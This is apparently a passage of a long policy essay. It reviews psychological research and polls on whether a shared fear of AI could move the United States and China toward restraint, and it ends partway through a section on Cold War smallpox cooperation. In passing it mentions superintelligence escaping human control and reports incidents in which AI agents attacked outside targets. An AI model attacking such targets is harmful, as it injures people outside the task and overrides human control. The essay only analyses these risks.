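Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed terror management theory in the mid-1980s. In-Mind's *Penetrating the Circle of Death* presents it as an explanation of why people kill and die for abstractions such as freedom, country or religion. According to the theory, people control their fear of death by believing in something that will outlast them, and a reminder of death makes them hold that belief more strongly. Foreigners who believe something else cast doubt on it, so people turn against them, even if the foreigners had nothing to do with the danger.

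Experimenters test how people respond to threat with a method called mortality salience. Some participants write about their own death while others write about something unpleasant but harmless, and then everyone answers the same questions. When Pyszczynski and colleagues tried this with Iranian and American students, thoughts of death increased support for extreme acts in both groups, from suicide bombings to military raids likely to kill civilians (*Thoughts of Death Increase Support for Extreme Actions*, University of Colorado at Colorado Springs, 2006). Among the Americans, the effect appeared in conservatives but not in liberals. Landau, Solomon and colleagues found in *Deliver Us From Evil* that reminders of death and of the September 11 attacks also made Americans more supportive of their president. If fear of AI works the same way, it could make two rival publics more warlike even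 though they share it.

Intergroup threat theory holds that people become hostile toward a group when they believe it threatens them. The threat can be realistic, meaning to their jobs, money or safety, or symbolic, meaning to their values and identity. The theory has a mixed record, since the importance of each kind of threat varies widely between countries and between target groups, according to *Group position and the genesis of threat*.

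Immo Fritsche and other psychologists start from helplessness instead. A person can do nothing about climate change alone but can belong to a group that seems able to act. Threatened people may therefore identify more strongly with their group, demand more conformity inside it and become less tolerant of outsiders. Shanaah, Fritsche and Osmundsen (2024) summarize several experiments, beginning with one that Fritsche's team published in 2012. Reminding Europeans or North Americans of climate change increased authoritarianism, ethnocentrism, racism and contempt for groups such as drug dealers. People don't hold drug dealers responsible for climate change, so blame can't explain the contempt for them.

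Feeling less in control may also divide people within one country. In *When Fear Breeds Division* (2025), people who felt more threatened had a worse opinion of those who disagreed with them, and a weaker sense of personal control accounted for the link. The result held when the researchers used nuclear contamination as the threat. Americans who fear AI might similarly turn against fellow Americans who disagree with them about slowing it down.

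These theories make different predictions about AI. If terror management theory is right, talk of human extinction could increase nationalism no matter who is to blame, because extinction includes one's own death. Intergroup threat theory predicts hostility toward China only among Americans who see dangerous AI as a threat from China. If people mainly want to regain control, the outcome depends on which group looks capable of dealing with AI. That group is usually the nation, although an international body with a record of success might also attract some loyalty.

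### How well terror management theory has held up

For many years terror management theory seemed to have excellent support. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues put the average effect of mortality salience at d = 0.82. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. But hardly any published estimate in this literature falls below zero, according to Replicability-Index, a blog that looks for signs of unreliable research. Small experiments on a modest effect should sometimes produce negative estimates by chance, so researchers have probably left failed studies unpublished.

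The largest test, Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4*, repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans who had thought about death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. To test whether replications fail because the people running them lack expertise, some laboratories used a protocol developed with the original authors, while others designed their own. Across 21 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants, the effect was 0.07 on a scale almost identical to d (95 percent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), less than a tenth of the average in the 2010 meta-analysis.

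Pyszczynski and two colleagues replied that several laboratories had tested fewer people than the project's own plan required. When they excluded those laboratories, they found the effect in the ones that had followed the original authors' advice. In *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) then ran the analysis many times with different rules about which studies to include and different starting assumptions. The statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles reports that most versions gave evidence against the effect. The reply identified a real departure from the plan, but its conclusion depends on a particular choice of which data to include.

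*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two further experiments on patriotism, which is closer to the subject here. One tested 101 Norwegians and the other 784 Americans, and neither reproduced the effect. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, did confirm, in an experiment with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories, that reminders of death can make thoughts of death come to mind more easily. That result is unsurprising, and the dispute is over whether those thoughts lead to hostility.

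Some psychologists still defend that step. One longtime opponent of terror management theory says his laboratory has found mortality salience effects more than a dozen times. Writing a few sentences about death may also be too weak a stimulus to show what months of real danger would do. But the 2006 findings on Iranians and Americans rest on the same procedure as the effect that failed to replicate, so they deserve similar doubt. Terror management theory gives only weak grounds for expecting that warnings of extinction will make Washington and Beijing more hostile.

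### Robots and a sense of common humanity

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) ran the experiments closest to Reagan's alien invasion scenario, reported in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* Their newspaper article about the experiments, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (Jackson, Gray and Castelo, 2020), compares robot workers to the invaders in the film *Independence Day*. The researchers expected robots to make differences among humans seem smaller, since Christians and Muslims, for example, have different beliefs but are all made of flesh and blood.

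| Study | Participants | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Rated their anxiety about robots and about human outgroups | More anxiety about robots went with less prejudice on three measures (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 2 | 323 | Read that robots were taking human jobs, or that this was a myth | Slightly less prejudice among those who read about the rise of robots (d of about 0.2) |
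| 3 | 599 | Rated outgroups as doctors, politicians or a child's spouse, with or without a robot among the candidates | Outgroups scored 7.7 points higher out of 100 when a robot was on the list |
| 4 | 729 | Divided bonuses in an imaginary community, with or without robot workers | White participants' pay gap between white and minority workers fell from $4.37 to $1.50 |
| 5 | 583 | Wrote about robot workers, an anxious moment or their breakfast | Those who wrote about robots identified with one more human group but were no less prejudiced overall |
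| 6 | 607 | Read that robots might soon marry people, take jobs and run for office, or read neutral instructions | Outgroups scored 5.2 points higher out of 100 after the passage about robots |

Across the six studies, the effect was small (d = 0.26). Jackson and colleagues found that it was about the same for people with different incomes and politics, and in the last study there was no clear difference between white, black and Hispanic Americans. They attribute the effect to common ingroup identity, the sense of belonging to one shared group. In the last study, participants who had read about robots chose pictures in which a circle labeled "you" overlapped more with a circle labeled "humanity."

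Several of the studies have weaknesses. In the first, the regression analyses measured each answer against that person's own average, which tends to make a high score on robots go with low scores on other questions. In the second, two of the three differences barely reached statistical significance and the other did not reach it. The third asked people to judge immigrants alongside a humanoid robot, so an immigrant may have seemed a better son-in-law only by comparison. The sixth told participants to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which hinted fairly strongly at the expected answer.

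The fifth study avoids most of these problems, and it is the one in which prejudice did not fall. Jackson and colleagues suspect that this result was due to chance or to a distracting task in which participants dragged groups into boxes. Either is possible, but if we trusted only this study, which has the cleanest comparison, we would conclude that thinking about robots makes people feel closer to humanity without making them treat outsiders better.

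The third and fourth studies reduced prejudice without presenting robots as a threat. Contrast with something nonhuman may therefore reduce prejudice more than fear does, and the aliens Reagan imagined might have had some effect even if they were peaceful. If so, diplomats would not need to frighten anyone, and the case for presenting AI as a common enemy would be weaker.

Jackson and colleagues also report evidence against their optimism. In data covering 37 countries and 42 years, prejudice grew more where automation advanced fastest, and rising unemployment explained part of the link. They suggest that robots unite people who see them as a separate kind of being, such as a humanoid on a factory floor. When people see automation only as an economic change, as with a self-checkout machine, they may compete with each other instead. A superintelligence with its own goals would look more like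 the humanoid, but today most people encounter AI as a product, and governments see it as a source of power.

### When automation turned people against immigrants

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, reached the opposite conclusion from 12 studies of 31,581 people. Seven of the studies used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. Respondents who thought automation was worse for workers tended to view immigrants more negatively. The link remained after the researchers accounted for political ideology and other worries about jobs, such as inflation and companies moving work overseas.

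In their other studies, people who worried about automation saw immigrants as more of a threat to both their economic position and their values, and were more likely to support restrictions on immigration. Both perceived threats, which match the two kinds in intergroup threat theory, helped explain the link between worry about automation and support for restrictions.

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz then tested whether automation could lead people to discriminate, in an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* Participants imagined a company that was about to lay off workers, either because it was restructuring or because new technology would do their work. They chose what percentage of each group of workers should go. Those who read about the technology chose to lay off a larger share of immigrants.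 The company was cutting costs and jobs in both versions, so job losses alone can't explain the difference.

Part of the disagreement with Jackson and colleagues may come from what the participants had to decide. In the imaginary community, everyone had a job and a basic salary, and the participant only handed out bonuses. In the company, some workers had become unnecessary, and the participant had to choose who would lose. A race for superintelligence is more like the layoffs, at least to governments that expect only one winner.

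Gamez-Djokic and Waytz have the advantage of a very large sample, but most of it comes from surveys that can't show which attitude came first. They also studied attitudes toward immigrants, who live in the same country as the respondents and compete with them for jobs. Few Americans who lose their job to a chatbot are likely to blame a Chinese researcher in Shanghai, though some might blame China for an AI arms race.

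### Who gets the blame

A common danger can make people pay less attention to group boundaries if it clearly comes from outside the groups. *Unite against* (Flade, Klar and Imhoff, 2019) tested this with a measure that participants can't easily fake. Participants see statements by black and white speakers and later try to remember who said what. If they mostly confuse speakers of the same race, they have been sorting the speakers by race without meaning to. In experiments with 183 and 144 participants in the United States, a common threat reduced this sorting.

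According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *My Enemy's Enemy Is My Friend*, participants mixed up speakers who had a common enemy even when the speakers didn't like each other, cooperate or share a goal, and even when the participants themselves weren't in danger. A common enemy may therefore unite people faster than the shared tasks at Robbers Cave did. But mixing up two speakers doesn't show that participants would trust either of them to keep a treaty.

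According to a chapter on COVID-19 carried by Social Science Space, a social research site, threats from outside a group tend to increase trust and cooperation within it, while threats from inside tend to undermine them. To an American, a rogue model from a Chinese company is an outside threat, and one from an American company is an inside threat. Each government can therefore build unity at home more easily by talking about the other's AI than about its own.

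Threats from inside a country might do more to improve relations between countries. The review *The Intergroup and Intragroup Dynamics of Group Threat* concludes that internal threats can weaken a group but may improve its relations with other groups. If Americans came to fear their own AI laboratories most, they might become more willing to deal with Beijing. That would help only if the Chinese were also worried about their own laboratories.

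A human rival also seems to motivate people more than an impersonal danger does. Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, had groups play a game in which they lost their earnings from time to time unless enough members contributed. They told some groups that the danger came from a competing group and others that it came from a harsh environment. People contributed more when they thought they faced a rival group. The sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote over a century ago that war with outsiders "makes peace inside," as quoted in Weisel and Zultan (2021), *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*.

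An AI that seemed to have intentions might motivate people nearly as much as a human rival would, though Barclay and Benard did not test this. If it didn't, politicians could still point to a human rival.

People sometimes blame the wrong cause for a threat. *Misattributed blame* (2021) finds that Americans whose jobs were at greater risk from automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor immigration limits, and argues that they were blaming foreigners for the effects of machines. *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (Buzzelli, 2023) finds the same misplaced blame in six advanced economies.

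Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that in three studies, the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that automation threatened jobs far more than trade or immigration did, but their views on immigration and trade did not change. So even good evidence that the danger lies in AI itself may not stop people from resenting a rival country. Officials with access to technical advice may respond better to such evidence than the public, but they also have more reason to keep blaming a rival.

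### A danger to survive or a prize to divide

Some of the psychologists who found that fear of death makes people warlike also found that a global danger can have the opposite effect. Pyszczynski and colleagues concluded in 2012 that awareness of climate change as a shared threat can, "at least under some circumstances," reduce support for war and promote international cooperation, according to Pacific Standard's *Accepting a Warming Planet Could Cool Urge To Go To War*. Those circumstances are worth identifying, since Fritsche's team found that reminders of climate change made people more authoritarian.

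In three studies with 840 people, Miao, Liu and colleagues (*Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity*, 2024) described war, air pollution and climate change as threats either to safety or to resources. The safety version increased cooperation between groups, and the resource version reduced it. Both versions described the same crises, so the choice of crisis can't explain the result. In the climate study, the difference came from how strongly people pursued their own group's interests.

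Miao, Liu and colleagues found in *Unity or Estrangement Under Crises?* that pandemics and earthquakes made people more willing to cooperate with other groups on tasks such as controlling outbreaks and building public medical systems. The effect was weaker when people thought resources were scarce.

AI is both a shared danger and an object of competition. A superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten everyone's safety, but one country can gain military dominance, advanced chips and profits from AI at another's expense. Leaders can stress the danger in speeches, but their officials will still be competing for these advantages when they negotiate. Climate change poses a similar problem because every country wants a stable climate but also wants to burn its own coal.

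In *United as one?*, Bukowski, de Lemus and colleagues ran four studies with 2,772 people during a real global threat, the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that threats to people as individuals and threats to the groups they belonged to had different implications for cooperation and for prejudice against ethnic minorities. Seeing everyone as one group also had the opposite implications for prejudice from seeing everyone as several groups in a coalition. The United States and China could at most form a coalition, so evidence about people who feel like one group may not carry over to them.

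*Common Identity, Humanity, and COVID-19*, another chapter excerpt from Social Science Space, notes that the virus threatened people everywhere. Threat made group members more loyal and supportive of each other, but it also strengthened the boundaries around their groups. This would make sense if people respond to a global danger through the group that looks after them, which in the pandemic was mostly the state.

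*Common threats promote patriotism* (2026) points the same way, reporting three studies with 955 people on dangers such as pandemics, pollution and economic crises. If fear of AI makes people love their country more, leaders may find it harder to accept limits that look like concessions, although patriotism isn't hostility and a patriot can support a treaty that protects his country. *Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) concludes that earlier relations between groups can determine whether a common threat helps or hinders their cooperation. Findings from strangers in an online experiment therefore need particular caution when applied to two armed rivals.

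### Whether anyone can do anything

People sometimes respond to a frightening message by deciding it isn't true. *Apocalypse Soon?* describes two experiments on global warming that support one explanation for this. Dire warnings conflict with the belief that the world is just and orderly, so people protect the belief by doubting the warning, and then become less willing to act. A campaign that dwelt on human extinction could therefore undermine the first premise of the common-enemy hypothesis, that governments believe the danger is real. The experiments suggest that less dire messages could work better.

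Helplessness may also make people want a strong authority. *Becoming authoritarian for the greater good?* (2022) considers why some people might accept authoritarian measures against COVID-19 and climate change, even if they reject authoritarian rule in principle. Such measures can seem to restore control and help a group reach its goals. A government with broad emergency powers could order its AI laboratories to stop, but it could also take them over and race rival states.

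*Let Man Have Dominion* reports a large survey experiment in which people who felt that automation threatened their status became more supportive of restricting both technology and immigration, so hostility and restraint increased together. An American who wanted to halt superintelligence and also distrusted China more than before would be a difficult ally for diplomats, but he might still support an agreement with strict inspections.

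Fear of a technology can also make people want it for their own side. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. The researchers expected people who saw more risk in AI to support these uses less, but those people supported them more. They suggest that some respondents may see military AI as a strategic necessity. The survey can't establish that fear caused the support, since someone who follows military news closely might both worry more about AI and want the army to have more of it. Support fell as the systems became more autonomous, and was lowest in every country for AI that kills without human control. People who accept AI as a weapon may still refuse to let it choose its own targets, which leaves governments some room to agree to keep humans in command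 even while they compete.

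## Surveys of whether people see AI as a shared danger or a contest

Experiments can show that a threat changes people's attitudes, but it takes polls to estimate roughly how many Americans and Chinese already fear AI and how many mainly want their own country to win. Majorities in both countries want AI regulated, and many people in both see the other country as a rival. Pollsters have seldom asked people to choose between safety and victory.

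### What Americans want

The best-known figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Sixty-four percent wanted superhuman AI either ruled out permanently or delayed until scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for prohibiting superintelligence, which is a reason for some caution, but Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the result.

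A later survey suggests that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, who were asked on June 10 and 11, 2026, to choose between pairs of policies. One was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, close to what the 64 percent had endorsed. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17. But when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards. Many Americans who say superintelligence should wait would probably settle for rules that let companies keep building more powerful systems.

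In the same survey, 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. That statement combines two claims, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, so the figure probably exaggerates how worried they are. Large majorities of both parties also wanted to keep AI from America's adversaries.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28 and found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important. Thirty-six percent thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the state that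 is behind has more reason to race, so a mistaken belief that one's country is behind could make it harder to win support for restraint.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a poll of 2,000 Americans that spring. Asked to rate from 0 to 10 how important American leadership in AI was and how concerned they would be if China led, 72 percent answered 6 or higher to each question. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from attitudes toward China in general, not from fear of AI. If so, teaching Americans about the dangers of AI may do little to reduce their worry about Chinese leadership.

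Concern about AI and support for American leadership in it can also rise together. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Pew found that 56 percent of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. But the two don't go together in every group. Women were more concerned about AI than men and placed less importance on American leadership.

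Americans are less hostile to China than these figures might suggest. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll conducted from July 18 to 30, 2025, 53 percent of Americans preferred friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 44 percent wanted to limit its growth, according to *US public sees China in more positive light* (Zhou, 2025) in the state-run newspaper China Daily. The question was about relations in general, and someone who wants more trade with China may still not want to share control of AI with it.

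### What Chinese respondents report

The most useful Chinese poll had people rate uncontrolled AI and rivalry with the United States on the same scale. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025 for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). Respondents rated how threatening each of 17 security challenges was to China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Competition with the United States ranked first, and uncontrolled general AI and superintelligence ranked thirteenth.

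| Challenge to China | Average score | Rated it relatively or very high |
|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 3.60 | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 44% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general AI and superintelligence | 2.86 | 30% |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 25% |

This ranking probably reflects how likely each danger seemed to respondents as well as how bad it would be. They rated nuclear war below uncontrolled AI, presumably because they thought such a war unlikely, not because they thought it would do little harm. Still, a person who thinks loss of control unlikely has little reason to give up an advantage over the United States to prevent it.

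*Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. In it, 73 percent agreed that the United States poses a threat to China's national security, and 79 percent said that it was trying to contain China's development and rise. But 71 percent saw common interests with the United States in global security, and 68 percent saw them in technological innovation. Many respondents apparently regard the United States as a threat and still want to work with it on the subjects that divide the two countries.

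Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked more specific questions of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Only 17 percent were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64 percent were not. A six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems was supported by 35 percent and opposed by 43 percent, whereas about 60 percent of Americans surveyed by YouGov the year before had supported a pause. Yet 61 percent of the students rejected the statement that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States." Most of them wanted cooperation without fearing extinction, so wanting to cooperate is poor evidence that people see AI as a common enemy.

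The wider Chinese public shares the students' optimism. In Stanford University figures quoted in the magazine Asterisk, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. Asterisk suggests that some of this optimism may be hard to tell apart from fear, in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who embraces AI for fear of being left behind could tell a pollster that he favors it, and a government could embrace it for the same reason.

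### Why two majorities can hide the answer

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The two views seem to conflict, yet the figures add up to 159 percent, so at least 59 percent of respondents must have held both.

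If the overlap is exactly 59 percent, then out of every 100 people, 59 want both safety rules and the lead, 21 want only the rules and 20 want only the lead. If keeping the rules meant losing the lead, support for the rules could range from 21 people, if all 59 chose the lead, to 80, if all 59 chose the rules. The same two poll results are therefore compatible with a large majority for either choice, and a larger overlap would widen the range.

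This also limits the use of polls in game models. The outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model depends on the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, and a poll about danger measures only the harm.

A general question about risk also can't show where people think the danger comes from. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 87 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States. A person who has such an attack in mind may tell a pollster that AI is very dangerous and, for that reason, want America to build more of it.

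### Questions that make people choose

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. Asked to choose, a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if that meant possibly giving up the lead to China. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. In a March 2025 survey by the same firm, a majority had supported slowing China's AI development, so these voters were not indifferent to the race.

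This result is better evidence for the common-enemy hypothesis than polls about danger alone, but the trade-off was mild. America would only "potentially" lose its lead under the rules, and losing a technological lead sounds much less serious than losing a war. Voters were also choosing rules, which need not involve giving up any capability. A harder question would be whether the United States should stop building superintelligence if there were a one in five chance that China would secretly finish it.

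Mentioning China changes some answers. In an older survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked Americans whether they preferred policies that let AI develop as quickly as possible. When it asked the same people again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, the share in favor rose by 14 points, but only to 33 percent. Some may have changed their answer because they thought they were expected to.

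In the same survey, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. Distrust was lower among Democrats (66 percent) than among Republicans. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans by American Compass, a group that favors export controls, 70 percent thought that the party controls China's private companies as well as its military. People who think this might trust a Chinese AI company's promises no more than the government's. They could oppose a treaty against superintelligence even if they fear it as much as anyone.

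In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented AI regulations and asked which they preferred. Having to choose makes it harder for people to ask for everything at once. The regulations varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

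Across all seven countries, people chose regulations aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Among the 2,036 Chinese participants, the preference was too weak to distinguish reliably from chance. Chinese participants preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference between the two. People in the other five countries preferred international rules, but the United States and China would have to make the most important bargain.

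American support for international control may depend on how a pollster describes it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* describes a survey in which Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavorably. But to manage advanced AI systems, they preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to the US government alone. "Multinational" may have made them think of allies. Vigers and Lall found that 61 percent of Americans wanted to develop AI with allies or friendly countries, which is very different from wanting to restrain it with China.

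An experiment published in 2019 comes closer to testing an appeal to shared danger. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Oxford researchers told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an argument for staying ahead. Others read a warning by Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and others read a similar warning with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for everyone's good. A control group read none of these.

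Everyone then judged whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might worsen the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages. The two answers had a correlation of −0.05, so support for cooperation barely predicted support for military investment. The Musk warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, by GovAI's estimate, but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. The appeal to common humanity had no clear effect on either.

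This is a weak result for Reagan's idea, though the danger in the experiment was war between the two countries rather than an AI that threatened both. Participants also read only a short news article. None of these surveys told some people that China would probably keep an agreement and others that it would probably cheat, so they can't show how much of the opposition to a treaty comes from distrust.

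### Officials, experts and scientists

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) comes closest to directly measuring how elites weigh catastrophe against defeat. The think tank surveyed American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. It asked how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, and how much risk they would tolerate before they stopped pushing for American leadership in AI. Sixty-one percent put the risk at or above their own limit.

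Many respondents must have been willing to accept only a low risk. Just 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, defined as at least 10 million deaths, at 5 percent or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21 percent of them thought the risk was below 5 percent and still too high. People who have spent their careers competing with other states can evidently be quite cautious about AI.

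But their greatest worry was misuse by adversaries, rather than AI itself. Seventy-two percent placed such misuse, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, among their top three concerns. An official who thinks the race is too dangerous but sees the enemy as the main danger might prefer a treaty, or might equally decide that leaving the race would be worse. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and the respondents may not be typical of serving officials. They also answered before the summer's incidents in which AI agents attacked outside targets, which would probably have made them more worried.

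There seems to be no comparable public survey of Chinese officials, or of legislators in either country. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else did. These people resemble officials in some ways, but they don't receive intelligence briefings or have to answer for losing a war.

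More is known about AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. This is good evidence that fear of AI is common in the profession, but it doesn't show whether researchers want their country to stop racing to develop AI, and many work for the companies in that race.

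Scientists from China and the West have also issued joint warnings. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, agreed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Policy experts also continue to hold dialogues, including talks between the Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution. In the Center's report on these talks, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a participant writes that many experts on both sides "share similar concerns" whatever their politics.

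These statements show that concern about losing control of AI isn't confined to the West, and that experts from both countries can describe the danger in the same words. They also suggest that the Chinese government tolerates discussion of the subject, since Chinese scientists probably wouldn't sign if it strongly objected. But the people who attend such meetings already care about the problem, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree. Signing is also easy for them, because a scientist who calls for a limit doesn't have to explain to a president why a rival has ignored it.

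Joint research is also a poor test of restraint. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and China has been America's largest foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017. This collaboration continued while Washington restricted chip exports to slow China down. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao, a deputy director of the Tsinghua center, doubts that the two countries can easily become partners in AI. She argues only that they share a responsibility not to contribute jointly to an existential risk.

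### A survey that would test the hypothesis

In a better survey, Americans and Chinese would answer the same questions at the same time. To separate fear of the technology from fear of the rival, participants would first estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence if their own country built it, and then if the rival did. A much higher estimate for the rival would mean that they fear the rival more than the technology. They would then say what risk of losing control they would accept to build it first, as the American security experts did.

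The main part would be an experiment in which half of the participants read evidence that nobody can yet control a superintelligence, whoever builds it, and the other half read about something unrelated. Everyone would then consider a treaty under which both countries stopped building more powerful systems. The survey would randomly vary the chance that the rival would comply, say 50, 80 or 95 percent, and whether inspectors would detect cheating within a month or a year. Participants would choose between the treaty and continuing the race, with no option to be both safe and ahead. To reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group they compared.

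If the common-enemy hypothesis is right, the evidence of danger should increase support for the treaty, even when some cheating is possible. If it increased support only at 95 percent compliance, verification would be the main obstacle and further warnings would achieve little. If it made people more eager to race, that would be the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

The survey should also measure what each public believes about the other. Suppose 65 percent of people in each country would accept a verified halt, but the average person in each guesses that only 30 percent of people in the other would. Each public might then reject a halt that both want. The researchers could tell half of the participants the true figure and ask about the halt again. They should also ask about the rival's government, since an American could believe that ordinary Chinese people want a halt and still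 expect Beijing to cheat.

Getting honest answers in China would be difficult. The students in Corvino and Li's survey answered anonymously but had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li warn that some may have given safe answers, especially about regulation and cooperation with the United States, where the results matched official policy. A list experiment could help. One group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many it agrees with. A second group does the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should stop building more powerful AI even if America might not." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement, but no respondent has revealed their own view of it.

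### Whether governments would listen

Even an excellent survey of the public would not show what either government will do. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which favors innovation and leaves much to companies, poorly matches what Americans say they want. Voters could in theory punish politicians for this, but the AI Policy Institute found that 74 percent of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue. Many politicians may therefore think they can wait.

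Republicans, whose party is in power, also care more than Democrats about leading in AI. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. A Republican president who gave up a lead would disappoint his own supporters more than his opponents', although the Change Research results suggest that many Republicans would accept stricter rules.

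Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections, and they have more power to shape opinion. The Tsinghua researchers tested how easily opinion shifts by giving some participants news reports about US-China relations before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. Those who read negative reports gave it 35, compared with 48 among those who read positive ones. A government that controls the main news outlets could probably prepare its public for an AI treaty or an AI race, whichever it chose.

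## Cold War cooperation on smallpox, accidental war and atomic control

Governments can ignore their voters, so the most direct evidence on the common-enemy hypothesis is how rival governments have acted when they faced the same danger. People who hope for an AI agreement often cite successful examples, such as the campaign against smallpox, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer. They say less about the failed attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946 to agree on international control of atomic energy.

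### Smallpox as a disease and as a weapon

Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. The Soviet Union made vaccination compulsory in 1919 and had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but travelers kept bringing it back from Asia. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed at the World Health Organization's assembly in Minneapolis that the world eradicate smallpox. He argued that this was possible and would benefit even countries that no longer had the disease, as *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* recounts.

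The organization's first assembly had already made smallpox a priority in 1948, and its regional office for the Americas voted in 1950 to start eradication there, according to *Re-assessing the Foundations*. The first director-general proposed a worldwide campaign in 1953 but made little progress. But the Soviet Union also offered vaccine. It began with 25 million doses of a freeze-dried type that survived hot climates, while Cuba gave 2 million doses of an older type. By the end of the 1970s, the Soviet Union had donated more than a billion doses.

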